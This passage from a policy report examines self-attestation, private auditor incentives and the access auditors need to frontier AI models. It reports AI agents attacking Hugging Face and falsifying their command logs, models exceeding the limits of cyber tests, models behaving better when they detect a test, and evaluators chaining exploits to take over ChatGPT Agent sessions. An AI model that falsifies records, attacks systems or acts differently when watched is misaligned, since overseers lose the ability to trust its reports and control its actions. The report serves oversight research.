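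The National Audit Office used the scheme's results in its January 2025 report on government cyber resilience. Independent reviewers had assessed 58 critical systems and found significant gaps, including low maturity in several fundamental controls. These results show how well departments protected their systems, but not what share of departments had rated themselves too highly. The results include weaknesses whether or not the department had admitted them.

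The 58 systems were not a random sample either. Departments had identified them as critical, so they may have been better protected than average, or older and harder to protect. The National Audit Office also counted at least 228 ageing "legacy" systems and concluded that the government did not know how vulnerable they were. Independent review of a self-assessment does not help with systems that the assessment leaves out.

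### The NHS toolkit

Every year, health organisations in England that handle patient data complete an online self-assessment called the Data Security and Protection Toolkit. Hospital trusts and other large bodies must also have an independent assessor check a sample of their answers.

The assessor gives separate judgements on the organisation's security and on how far its answers deserve confidence. For the second, the assessor compares the answers with what the evidence supports. A hospital that admits its backups are poor would do badly on security but well on confidence. A hospital that claims to have tested its backups but cannot produce a record of any test would do badly on both.

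This separation helps any regulator that wants honest self-reports, because it lets an organisation earn credit for admitting a weakness. Under an ordinary pass mark, such as the 88 points set for US defence suppliers, admitting a weakness counts against the organisation.

A national summary of the confidence ratings would be one of the best available measures of overstatement, but none appears to be public. A summary would also need careful interpretation, because organisations can correct their answers between the assessment and the final submission. The published answers may therefore be more accurate than those the assessor saw, which helps readers but hides the size of the original errors.

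The assessors are often the organisation's own internal auditors, whose work is a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms, however well they do it.

### Two reports on the same US agency

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the chief information officer of a US federal agency reports on its security measures. The agency's inspector general also arranges an independent evaluation of the same security programme every year, but neither report is a condition for the other.

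The two officials answer different questions, so comparing their yearly reports does not directly measure overstatement by each large agency. The information chief reports many specific facts, such as how many users need a second login factor. The inspector general rates the maturity of whole areas of work on a five-level scale, where the fourth level normally counts as effective.

Suppose a chief information officer reports that 95 per cent of users have a second login factor, and the inspector general rates the agency's control of user accounts at level two. Both can be accurate, because the agency may have issued the login devices without a reliable process for closing the accounts of people who leave. The inspector general would have to recheck the 95 per cent figure to measure any overstatement.

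The arrangement still has an advantage over occasional audits. The information chief knows that an evaluation will follow within a year, so the threat of a check does not fade as it would over a three-year cycle. The inspector general also learns which problems recur. But an agency that reports inaccurately keeps the right to report on itself and mainly faces criticism from Congress and the White House.

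### Australian agencies that rated themselves too highly

Australian auditors have made the comparison that the other regimes mostly lack. They took agencies' own ratings and asked for the evidence.

In 2021 the Australian National Audit Office examined federal bodies that rate themselves every year against the government's protective security policy. Three of the bodies it selected said they had fully implemented at least one of four mandatory security measures, which include installing software updates promptly and limiting administrator rights. Two of the three had made inaccurate claims.

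The Audit Office of New South Wales published a similar audit the same year. All nine agencies it covered had overstated their maturity on at least one of the state's 20 mandatory requirements. Seven could not support the ratings they had given themselves on the Essential Eight, a set of basic technical defences the federal government recommends.

How strongly the nine-out-of-nine result suggests dishonesty depends on how many ratings each agency gave. If an agency rates itself on 20 requirements and each rating has an independent one-in-ten chance of being too high, about 88 per cent of agencies will overstate at least one. The result on the Essential Eight is more worrying because it concerns a short list of measures that an agency should be able to document, although a missing record does not prove that the agency failed to take the measure.

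The auditors did not choose agencies at random in either case. The federal result comes from three bodies that had made strong claims, and such bodies are the most likely to have overstated. The nine state agencies were mostly large departments, which have more staff to do the work properly than small agencies but also more systems to track. The audits show that well-resourced organisations with no contract at stake can rate their own maturity wrongly, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens across Australian government as a whole.

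Departments also have less reason than contractors to overstate their self-assessments, because no contract depends on the result. A high score could help MORSECORP win work, while a department gains mainly a better report to ministers and fewer awkward questions. If departments still overstate, misunderstanding and optimism probably explain much of it.

### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | Order | Who examines | How long it lasts | Sanction | Measured overstatement |
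|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Importer Self-Assessment | Passed audit or lighter review, then self-assessment | Customs | No end date; 12 months to apply after an audit | Removal from the programme; ordinary penalties | Members' declarations 99.5% compliant, all importers 98.5%; cause unknown |
| EU self-assessment | Official examination, then self-assessment | Customs | No end date; company reports changes | Revocation, or annulment from the start | No published figure found |
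| UK GovAssure | Self-assessment, then review | Independent reviewer | Yearly cycle | Improvement plan | Gaps found in 58 systems; no overall comparison with self-ratings |
| NHS toolkit | Self-assessment, then review before final submission | Internal or outside assessor | One year | Poor published status; improvement plan | Assessor rates it for each organisation; no national figure found |
| US federal agencies | Both every year | Inspector general | One year | Criticism and pressure to improve | Reports answer different questions |
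| Australian federal bodies | Self-rating, then occasional audit | National auditor | Yearly self-rating | Public criticism | 2 of 3 strong claims inaccurate |
| New South Wales agencies | Self-rating, then occasional audit | State auditor | Yearly self-rating | Public criticism | 9 of 9 overstated at least one requirement |

These data do not show whether an audit before self-assessment makes reports more accurate. ISA members had a low error rate in customs declarations, while the Australian agencies often overstated their security controls, so the two results are not directly comparable. An importer may file thousands of declarations a year, nearly all of them routine, so a 99.5 per cent compliance rate does not rule out a serious error in one product line. An agency gives itself a few dozen ratings and counts as overstating if even one is too high.

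The importers were also volunteers whom officials had accepted, while the agencies had to report even if they were not ready. Selection alone could explain the importers' lower error rate, even if no examination had changed anyone's behaviour.

From 2012, Customs admitted some importers after they passed an audit and others after the lighter review, and it had records of their declarations from before and after they joined. It could have checked a random sample of declarations from both groups, allowing for differences in size and type of goods. If the audited importers had improved more than the others after joining, that would have been evidence that the audit itself helped, though weaker evidence than the random audits of taxpayers provide.

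## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Customs officers, inspectors general and national auditors work for the public. The US defence programme instead planned to rely on private assessors hired by the suppliers, and American AI laws are moving toward the same arrangement. If passing an audit is the condition for self-attestation, a company that such an auditor wrongly passes will be allowed to self-attest.

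A private auditor faces much the same calculation as the company in the incentive model. Suppose an honest failing report would cost the auditor a client worth $2 million in future profit, while losing the right to audit would cost it $10 million. An auditor that cares only about money will then give a false pass whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent. The hope of another contract next year is enough to motivate this, even without a bribe or a fee tied to the result.

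### False passes in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half to a treatment group and left the others under the ordinary rules.

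| | Ordinary audits | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee that covers proper measurement |
| Who re-checks the readings | Nobody routinely | Independent technical staff, at a random sample of plants |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for more accurate auditors, from the second year |

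Ordinary audits failed to report most violations. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. If the limit were 150, for example, an auditor might report 140 for a plant that emitted 250.

Such a cluster does not prove fraud on its own, because plants might clean up just enough to comply. The independent measurements ruled out that explanation in Gujarat. The US Department of Defense could look for a cluster of supplier scores at or just above the pass mark of 88, but it would also have to reassess some of those suppliers to learn whether their scores were false.

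Requiring plants to pass these audits before they could self-attest would have achieved almost nothing. Out of every 100 plants, 93 would have passed, and at least 52 of those 93 (about 56 per cent) were over the limit. If the regulator had let every plant self-attest without an audit, 59 per cent would have been over the limit.

Auditors in the treatment group were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. If that reduction applied evenly to the figures above, about ten violators in every 100 plants would still have passed, and one in five passes would have been wrong. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the treatment plants, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it.

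Better audits also led the plants in the treatment group to cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once the reports were accurate. The experiment did not test whether plants would then have reported honestly on themselves, because the auditors filed the reports.

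### Which part of the treatment worked

Random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the re-checks all began together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but its effect is also hard to isolate because the auditors had learned by then that the re-checks were real. Testing every combination of assignment, central payment and re-checks would have meant splitting the plants into eight groups of about 59, probably too few in each group to detect modest differences.

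The parts may well depend on each other. An auditor with a random assignment and a fixed fee gains nothing by pleasing the plant or by measuring carefully, and it can save money by making up the report in the office. Re-checks give it a reason to do the work, but re-checks alone would leave it dependent on the plant for next year's contract. In the example above, random assignment removes most of the $2 million at stake, while re-checks raise the chance that a false report is caught.

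Re-checking an audit is harder for AI than for chimneys, where a second team can put a probe in the same place. A second AI auditor could rerun a recorded test on a stored copy of the model, but two honest teams may disagree about how dangerous the model is because one is better at drawing out what it can do. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check could then penalize the better team. A safer rule would reduce an auditor's pay only for proven errors, such as reporting a test that never took place.

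### California's rules for AI auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the act's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

To register, an auditor lists the laws it audits against and any certifications it holds, describes its services in up to 500 words, and files a standard procedure for its audits. It doesn't have to pass an exam or show a minimum amount of experience. The act requires it to staff each audit with people who together have the necessary skills, but the state does not test this beforehand.

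The act's rules on conflicts of interest are more demanding:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
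- Nobody may take part who held a relevant post at the client in the previous 12 months.

The second rule matters because the few organisations that understand frontier AI may be asked both to advise developers and to test their models. A firm that designed a developer's test for bioweapon risks could not later audit that test. It might still be able to audit the developer's computer security, unless its earlier fees were large enough to impair its independence.

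The rule on jobs is weaker than in an earlier draft, which would have barred an auditor from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final act, an auditor can ask the client for a job as soon as the audit ends, so one who hopes to work for a frontier developer still has a reason to avoid annoying it.

Under California's rules, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as in the ordinary audits in Gujarat. It can approach several auditors and hire the one that seems easiest to satisfy. Under the act, reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a conflict of interest.

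The auditor's report must give the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them. It must suggest fixes for deficiencies where appropriate and state whether the company followed its own safety rules. The auditor must also list anything in scope that it did not assess and any important gaps in its access. A regulator that saw this list could tell whether the company had passed a thorough audit or a superficial one.

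The auditor gives the report to the company, and the act does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. By signing, the auditor confirms only that it carried out the audit as the act requires. It must keep its reports and evidence for ten years, which would help investigators who already suspected something. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them.

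The agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct, and can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. The act also protects the auditor's employees if they report violations. There are no routine re-checks, so catching a false pass depends largely on insiders, as it does with defence suppliers' scores.

### The voluntary tier and the governor's order

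The second law, SB 813, creates a higher tier. The agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must write criteria that cover at least an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. An IVO may charge the company market rates but may not agree to payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, for example over false statements in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity.

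Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence, but the law does not require it to report its audit findings. A state official could learn from these reports that an IVO had started taking money from a developer's investor, but not whether the IVO had ever failed anyone it audited.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, but it gives them a legal incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, though the phrase's exact meaning is unclear. A false pass could therefore have some value to a developer even where no audit is required.

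Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. A California Assembly analysis describes a state commission that would have written both minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding safety standards. The final law leaves the agency to draw on existing standards and consult working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that lawmakers should decide where independent verification is necessary before they regulate the organisations that might do it. It also thought the bill did too little to ensure that auditors are competent. The second objection is stronger, because a legislature that requires audits before there are competent auditors may create the same shortage of assessors that the defence programme had. There is a good case for preparing the auditors first.

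Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadlines forward on 18 September in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must now publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and open the register by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. He did not change the date of the ban on unregistered auditors, so a developer could still hire one for 13 months after the register opens.

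The order also asked for advice on placing IVOs inside AI companies and having them verify the companies' safety documents. The resulting recommendations, published in November, would make independent verification mandatory throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license IVOs and consider assigning them to developers itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

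IVOs would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would address the main weakness of the reports under AB 1405. These requirements would take effect only if the legislature passes them.

### Competition between private verifiers

One argument for private verifiers is that officials understand frontier models less well than the people who build them, and that rules written in advance go out of date. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has therefore proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Dean Ball supports a similar arrangement, which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation.

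*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the case for independent verification organizations (IVOs), then argues against the way lawmakers have applied the idea. Supporters expect IVOs to be closer to the technology than any agency, and expect competition to keep their standards current. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five approved IVOs, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed ones.

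The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. Competition makes businesses better at providing what their customers want, and a developer may want a quick pass at least as much as a careful examination. The Gujarat results support this objection, since auditors there competed for plants' business and passed most violators.

Under Hadfield's proposal, the government would hold private regulators to account for safety and could take away the licence of one that was too lenient. But it would first have to identify the lenient ones. It could judge private regulators of self-driving cars by crash rates within a year or two. For disasters that may never happen, it would have to examine the regulators' work directly, which requires much of the expertise that the proposal was meant to save the government from needing.

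The state could also assign verifiers and still have them compete on accuracy, by giving more assignments to those whose earlier work had held up best in re-checks. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's November recommendations, so someone can support licensed private verifiers without supporting developers' freedom to choose them.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes for the auditor | Part of the Gujarat treatment | Main weakness for AI |
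|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A failing report no longer costs it a client | Yes | Few auditors to choose from |
| Pooled fees | The client cannot cut or withhold its pay | Yes | Someone has to set fees for very different audits |
| Government re-checks | A false pass is more likely to come to light | Similar checks by independent staff | The state needs skilled staff of its own |
| Auditor liability | A false pass costs more once it comes to light | No | Small auditors cannot pay for large harms |
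| Mandatory insurance | An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk | No | Claims may be too rare to correct its mistakes |

Random assignment helps more when there are more auditors. If one of five auditors is lenient, a developer that can choose freely will find it, but a developer assigned an auditor at random has only a 20 per cent chance of getting it. If there are only two auditors and one is lenient, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

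Developers might reasonably ask to reject an auditor that they don't trust with their secrets. But if a regulator picks at random from five auditors, one of them lenient, a developer that may reject the first pick without giving a reason can double its chance of getting the lenient one from 20 to 40 per cent. The regulator should therefore accept rejections only for stated reasons, such as the auditor's work for a competitor.

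Under a pooled system, developers would pay into a fund and the regulator would pay the auditors. Neither of California's laws creates such a fund. According to CalMatters, the November recommendations include a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project, and the developers would still pay the auditors.

Government re-checks look affordable if there are few developers. If auditors complete ten audits a year and officials re-check two at random, each audit has a 20 per cent chance of being re-checked. That is just enough to deter the auditor in the opening example, provided the re-checks catch every false pass. If they miss half, officials would have to re-check four of the ten audits.

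Liability is a weak deterrent when detection is unlikely. If the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent, an auditor tempted by $2 million would need to face a loss of $40 million to be deterred, which a small nonprofit could not pay. Heavy liability might also drive capable auditors out of a field that has few of them.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example shows how severe the loss of reputation can be, but also that the threat of that loss was not enough to prevent the failure.

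The AI Frontiers essay favours mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer risks its own money on its assessment. A developer could still look for a cheap insurer, but that insurer would have to pay if it misjudged the risk and the harm led to a claim. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as break-ins by AI agents. For rare disasters, an insurer could charge too little for years without receiving a claim, and the damage might then exceed what it could pay.

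Random assignment with re-checks therefore seems the best starting point for audits that give a company the right to self-attest. It has experimental support as part of a package of measures, and it doesn't depend on a disaster to reveal a bad auditor. It should be combined with pooled fees, because a developer that controlled payment could still put pressure on a randomly assigned auditor.

### How many AI auditors there are and who funds them

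Nobody appears to have published a count of qualified AI auditors, and there is no agreed test of who is qualified. California's register will provide a rough count from December 2027, but it will include anyone who completes the paperwork. The number of designated IVOs may be more informative, although it will depend on how strict the state's criteria are.

In June 2026, the European Union appointed 60 people to a scientific panel whose members can alert the European Commission if a general-purpose model presents a serious risk (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). The panel does not carry out routine audits, but a public body, not a developer, chose its members.

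An outside examiner can depend on a developer without taking a fee. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the nonprofit METR recently investigated the agents' behaviour. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web. The investigators needed an AI model to help them read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents, and they used one from the same family as a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

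The free access does not show that METR softened its findings, and METR disclosed the problem with the model. But an auditor without a rich donor or a government budget could not easily have paid $400,000 for one inquiry, so it would have had to do less or accept the developer's help. A pooled fund could cover such costs. An auditor could also use a competitor's model to read the evidence if the developer's secrets were adequately protected.

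Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. An unpaid auditor can feel this pressure too, because it has little to examine without the developer's cooperation. Pooled fees would not remove the pressure unless the law also required developers to give whichever auditor the state assigned access to their systems.

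## What an auditor needs to see of a proprietary AI model

How much access such a law should require depends on what the developer claims. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. That is enough to test a public chatbot's refusals, but not to find out who can copy its weights. The auditor needs deep access to check that, meaning access to staff and to non-public material such as the weights, versions of the model without safeguards, training records and internal documents.

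### Five claims and what would test them

| What the developer claims | Evidence that would test it | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Determined attempts by experts to get harmful help; a review of the developer's own tests | A version without safeguards, its raw reasoning, test records |
| The safeguards hold | Attempts to break them; records of past misuse | The public product, each safeguard separately, misuse logs |
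| The weights are secure | Permission lists, access logs, a trial break-in | Security systems and staff |
| Internal use is contained | What AI agents did inside the company, and whether monitoring noticed | Unreleased models, activity logs, incident records |
| The company followed its safety framework | Dated test results, approvals and exceptions | Internal documents, private interviews with staff |

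A model that refuses to explain how to grow anthrax may still contain the answer. An auditor with only the public version can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is only refusing to give it, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. METR (2026) therefore needed more than the public product for its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, along with the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers.

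To check a developer's claim that only 12 engineers can copy the weights, an auditor needs the permission lists, the access logs and perhaps a team that tries to break in. The auditor doesn't need the weights, and holding a copy would give thieves another target.

An auditor also needs access to unreleased models to judge how a company uses AI internally. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's released products would have missed that model.

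An auditor may be able to check whether a company followed its safety framework without seeing the model. Suppose the framework requires the company to test before every release whether the model would help with biological weapons. The auditor can compare the date of the test report with the release date, and ask the testers in private whether a manager overruled them. This gets harder if the framework requires only "adequate" safeguards, because the auditor has to decide what the company promised.

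### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests to a public model and the safeguards block all of them. If each request is an independent trial with the same chance p of getting through, the probability that all 1,000 are blocked is (1 − p)^1000. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, this would happen only 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor can put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the rate. Across ten million similar requests, that bound would still allow up to 30,000 failures.

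The true rate may be much lower. But even at one failure in 10,000 requests, the auditor would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and ten million requests would produce about 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, since 1,000 usable answers about nerve agents could be a disaster, while the same number of rude replies would be a nuisance.

If a model never fails in testing, the upper bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. For a bound of one in a million, the auditor would need three million requests without a failure. If an expert took ten minutes to judge each reply, the work would take 500,000 hours. Software can grade replies faster, but it also makes mistakes.

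Real tests are usually weaker than this arithmetic suggests, because the requests are rarely independent. If the 1,000 requests are 20 rewordings of each of 50 ideas, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the auditor effectively has only 50 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 6 per cent, or nearly 600,000 failures in ten million requests.

Attackers don't choose their requests at random. Once one finds a wording that works, thousands of others can copy it. More broadly, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, finds it very hard to make sure that test results apply much beyond the settings of the test (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

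Deep access can make the same number of tests more informative. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and a separate filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful answers that remain, so one harmful request in 10,000 succeeds. An outsider sees only the combined result and would need about 30,000 trials with no successes to support that figure. An auditor who can switch off each safeguard in turn could roughly estimate each 1 per cent failure rate from about a thousand trials.

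Multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. A request in code might get past both, so the auditor would also have to collect the attacks that got past the model and test them on the filter.

### What outside assessors do at present

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Developers bring in outsiders to confirm the developer's own assessment, to test the same claim by different methods, or to supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

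A developer that says outsiders "tested" its model could mean several things. For example, a firm that designs a test for bioweapon risks for the developer has done useful work, but it hasn't checked whether the developer's claims are true. A regulator that requires an audit before accepting self-attestation would need assessors to examine the developer's evidence and also use their own methods.

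Outside assessors can check a developer's assessment by repeating its tests, usually those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, repeating tests often exposes subtle problems, such as scoring errors or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. But the assessors may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to get.

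Auditors can also review the test's design. A model may score well on questions about pathogens because it knows general microbiology, even if it couldn't help someone build a weapon. A design review can find this flaw, but it can't catch errors developers make when running the test.

The third method is to review the whole argument from test results to conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published such a review of the section on AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

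This review found that Anthropic expressed more confidence than its evidence supported, a form of overstatement that may be common in AI safety, but it did not show that Anthropic's conclusion was false. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR had seen some of the non-public evidence in other work with Anthropic, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

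*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* covers outside checks on a company's claim that it followed its own safety framework. Such reviews could improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but they could also add costs, put information security at risk and damage the company's reputation. The paper sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive answers to six practical questions, including what the reviewer may read, how much the public learns and how the findings affect decisions about development and release. This last question matters most if audits are a condition for self-attestation, because finding that a company broke its framework achieves little if the company can release the model anyway.

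The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in what the auditor can judge:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor can judge | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best current practice, and their baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on the company's word | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
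| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and whether the company is deceiving the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

An audit precondition based on AAL-1 would be partly circular, because the developer would earn the right to attest for itself by passing an audit that relied heavily on its own statements. AAL-1 may be enough for a narrow claim about one product, but claims about internal use or weight security concern the whole company and would need at least AAL-2.

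### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented example of deep access after an incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions about what the agents did and why. They also agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. They could therefore describe the incident in detail but could not say whether OpenAI's internal use of AI was now contained.

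OpenAI at first invited the team for two days and gave it about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice. On the third visit, the team finally received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board where the attack developed. If the work had ended on schedule, the report would have relied on about a fifth of the transcripts the team eventually saw, all picked by the company under investigation.

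The team then tested whether the new set was complete by taking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced every message, up to about 3 per cent could still have been missing at 95 per cent confidence.

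An auditor of a defence supplier worries that the company may have falsified its records. Some of the AI agents studied by Wijk and colleagues had falsified theirs. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The researchers saw only small, obvious attempts at this, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on logs of an AI system's behaviour should therefore check that the system could not alter them.

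The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each set of data. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators found no sign that this was false, but an important part of the audit still depended on a self-attestation.

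OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how the research model was trained. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and Wijk and colleagues made changes in response. In a footnote, they say they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting and redacting it, but that they stand by their conclusions.

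If self-attestation required an independent audit, a developer that refused auditors access would lose the right to self-attest. Auditors would then have less reason to hold back for fear of losing access.

### Why developers hold back

Developers worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The worry is reasonable, but the details of training that a company most wants to hide may also explain why a model is dangerous. One proposal is to have employees watch the evaluators work, but this would probably make other staff less frank. Another is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time, which would make audits harder to staff because there are so few evaluators.

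Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Such summaries call for caution, because the AI agents that helped the Hugging Face team read the evidence made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Secrecy does not always prevent access, however. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning.

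A company worried that someone will steal its weights has good reason not to send copies to auditors, but it can still give them deep access by letting them work on its machines, in its offices or in a secure facility, and take away only their results. The security of the auditor's own equipment also matters. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had acted beyond the intended limits of cyber tests at two outside testing partners, partly because of how the tests were set up.

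Some audit findings are dangerous to publish, such as a method for defeating a bioweapon safeguard. The auditor can report these first to the developer so that it can fix the problem, then in full to the regulator, and finally to the public with the method left out. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division between full and summarised reports.

Government evaluators can help because they may hold classified knowledge that neither the developer nor a private auditor has. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought the holes were useless to an attacker, and it would have understated the problem if it had stopped testing then. After further work, it combined them with another technique and could take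 over the user's session about half the time.

Developers have reasons to keep tests short, since outside assessors take up staff time and computing power and can delay a release. But METR told The Decoder that fully investigating an incident could take weeks or months, though narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. For ordinary releases, auditors could start while the model is still in training. Evaluators cited in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) argue that a check at the end of development can miss behaviour that arises during training or internal use.

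Non-disclosure terms can be a bigger obstacle than limited access, because they restrict what auditors can tell anyone else. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Its sources said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

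A workable compromise lets the company remove information in a few named categories and lets the evaluator say publicly if something important is missing. METR already puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they know whether it objected.

A written finding can also become evidence in court. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer facing such suits may not want an outsider to document its faults. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow best practice.

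That protects the auditor but gives the developer little benefit. A regulator could reduce penalties for faults that the developer reports and fixes promptly, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could then escape the consequences of a known danger by letting an auditor find it.

The last obstacle comes from the model rather than the developer, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. If so, 1,000 clean tests are weak evidence about the next ten million uses. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR raised this concern in its reviews of Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus models. METR still broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low.

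An auditor with deep access can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real work inside the company, and search its raw reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. Searching the reasoning worked fairly well in the Hugging Face case, where the agents put great effort into faking the record of their actions but apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning. Later models' reasoning may be harder to read.

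### What became of the September pledges

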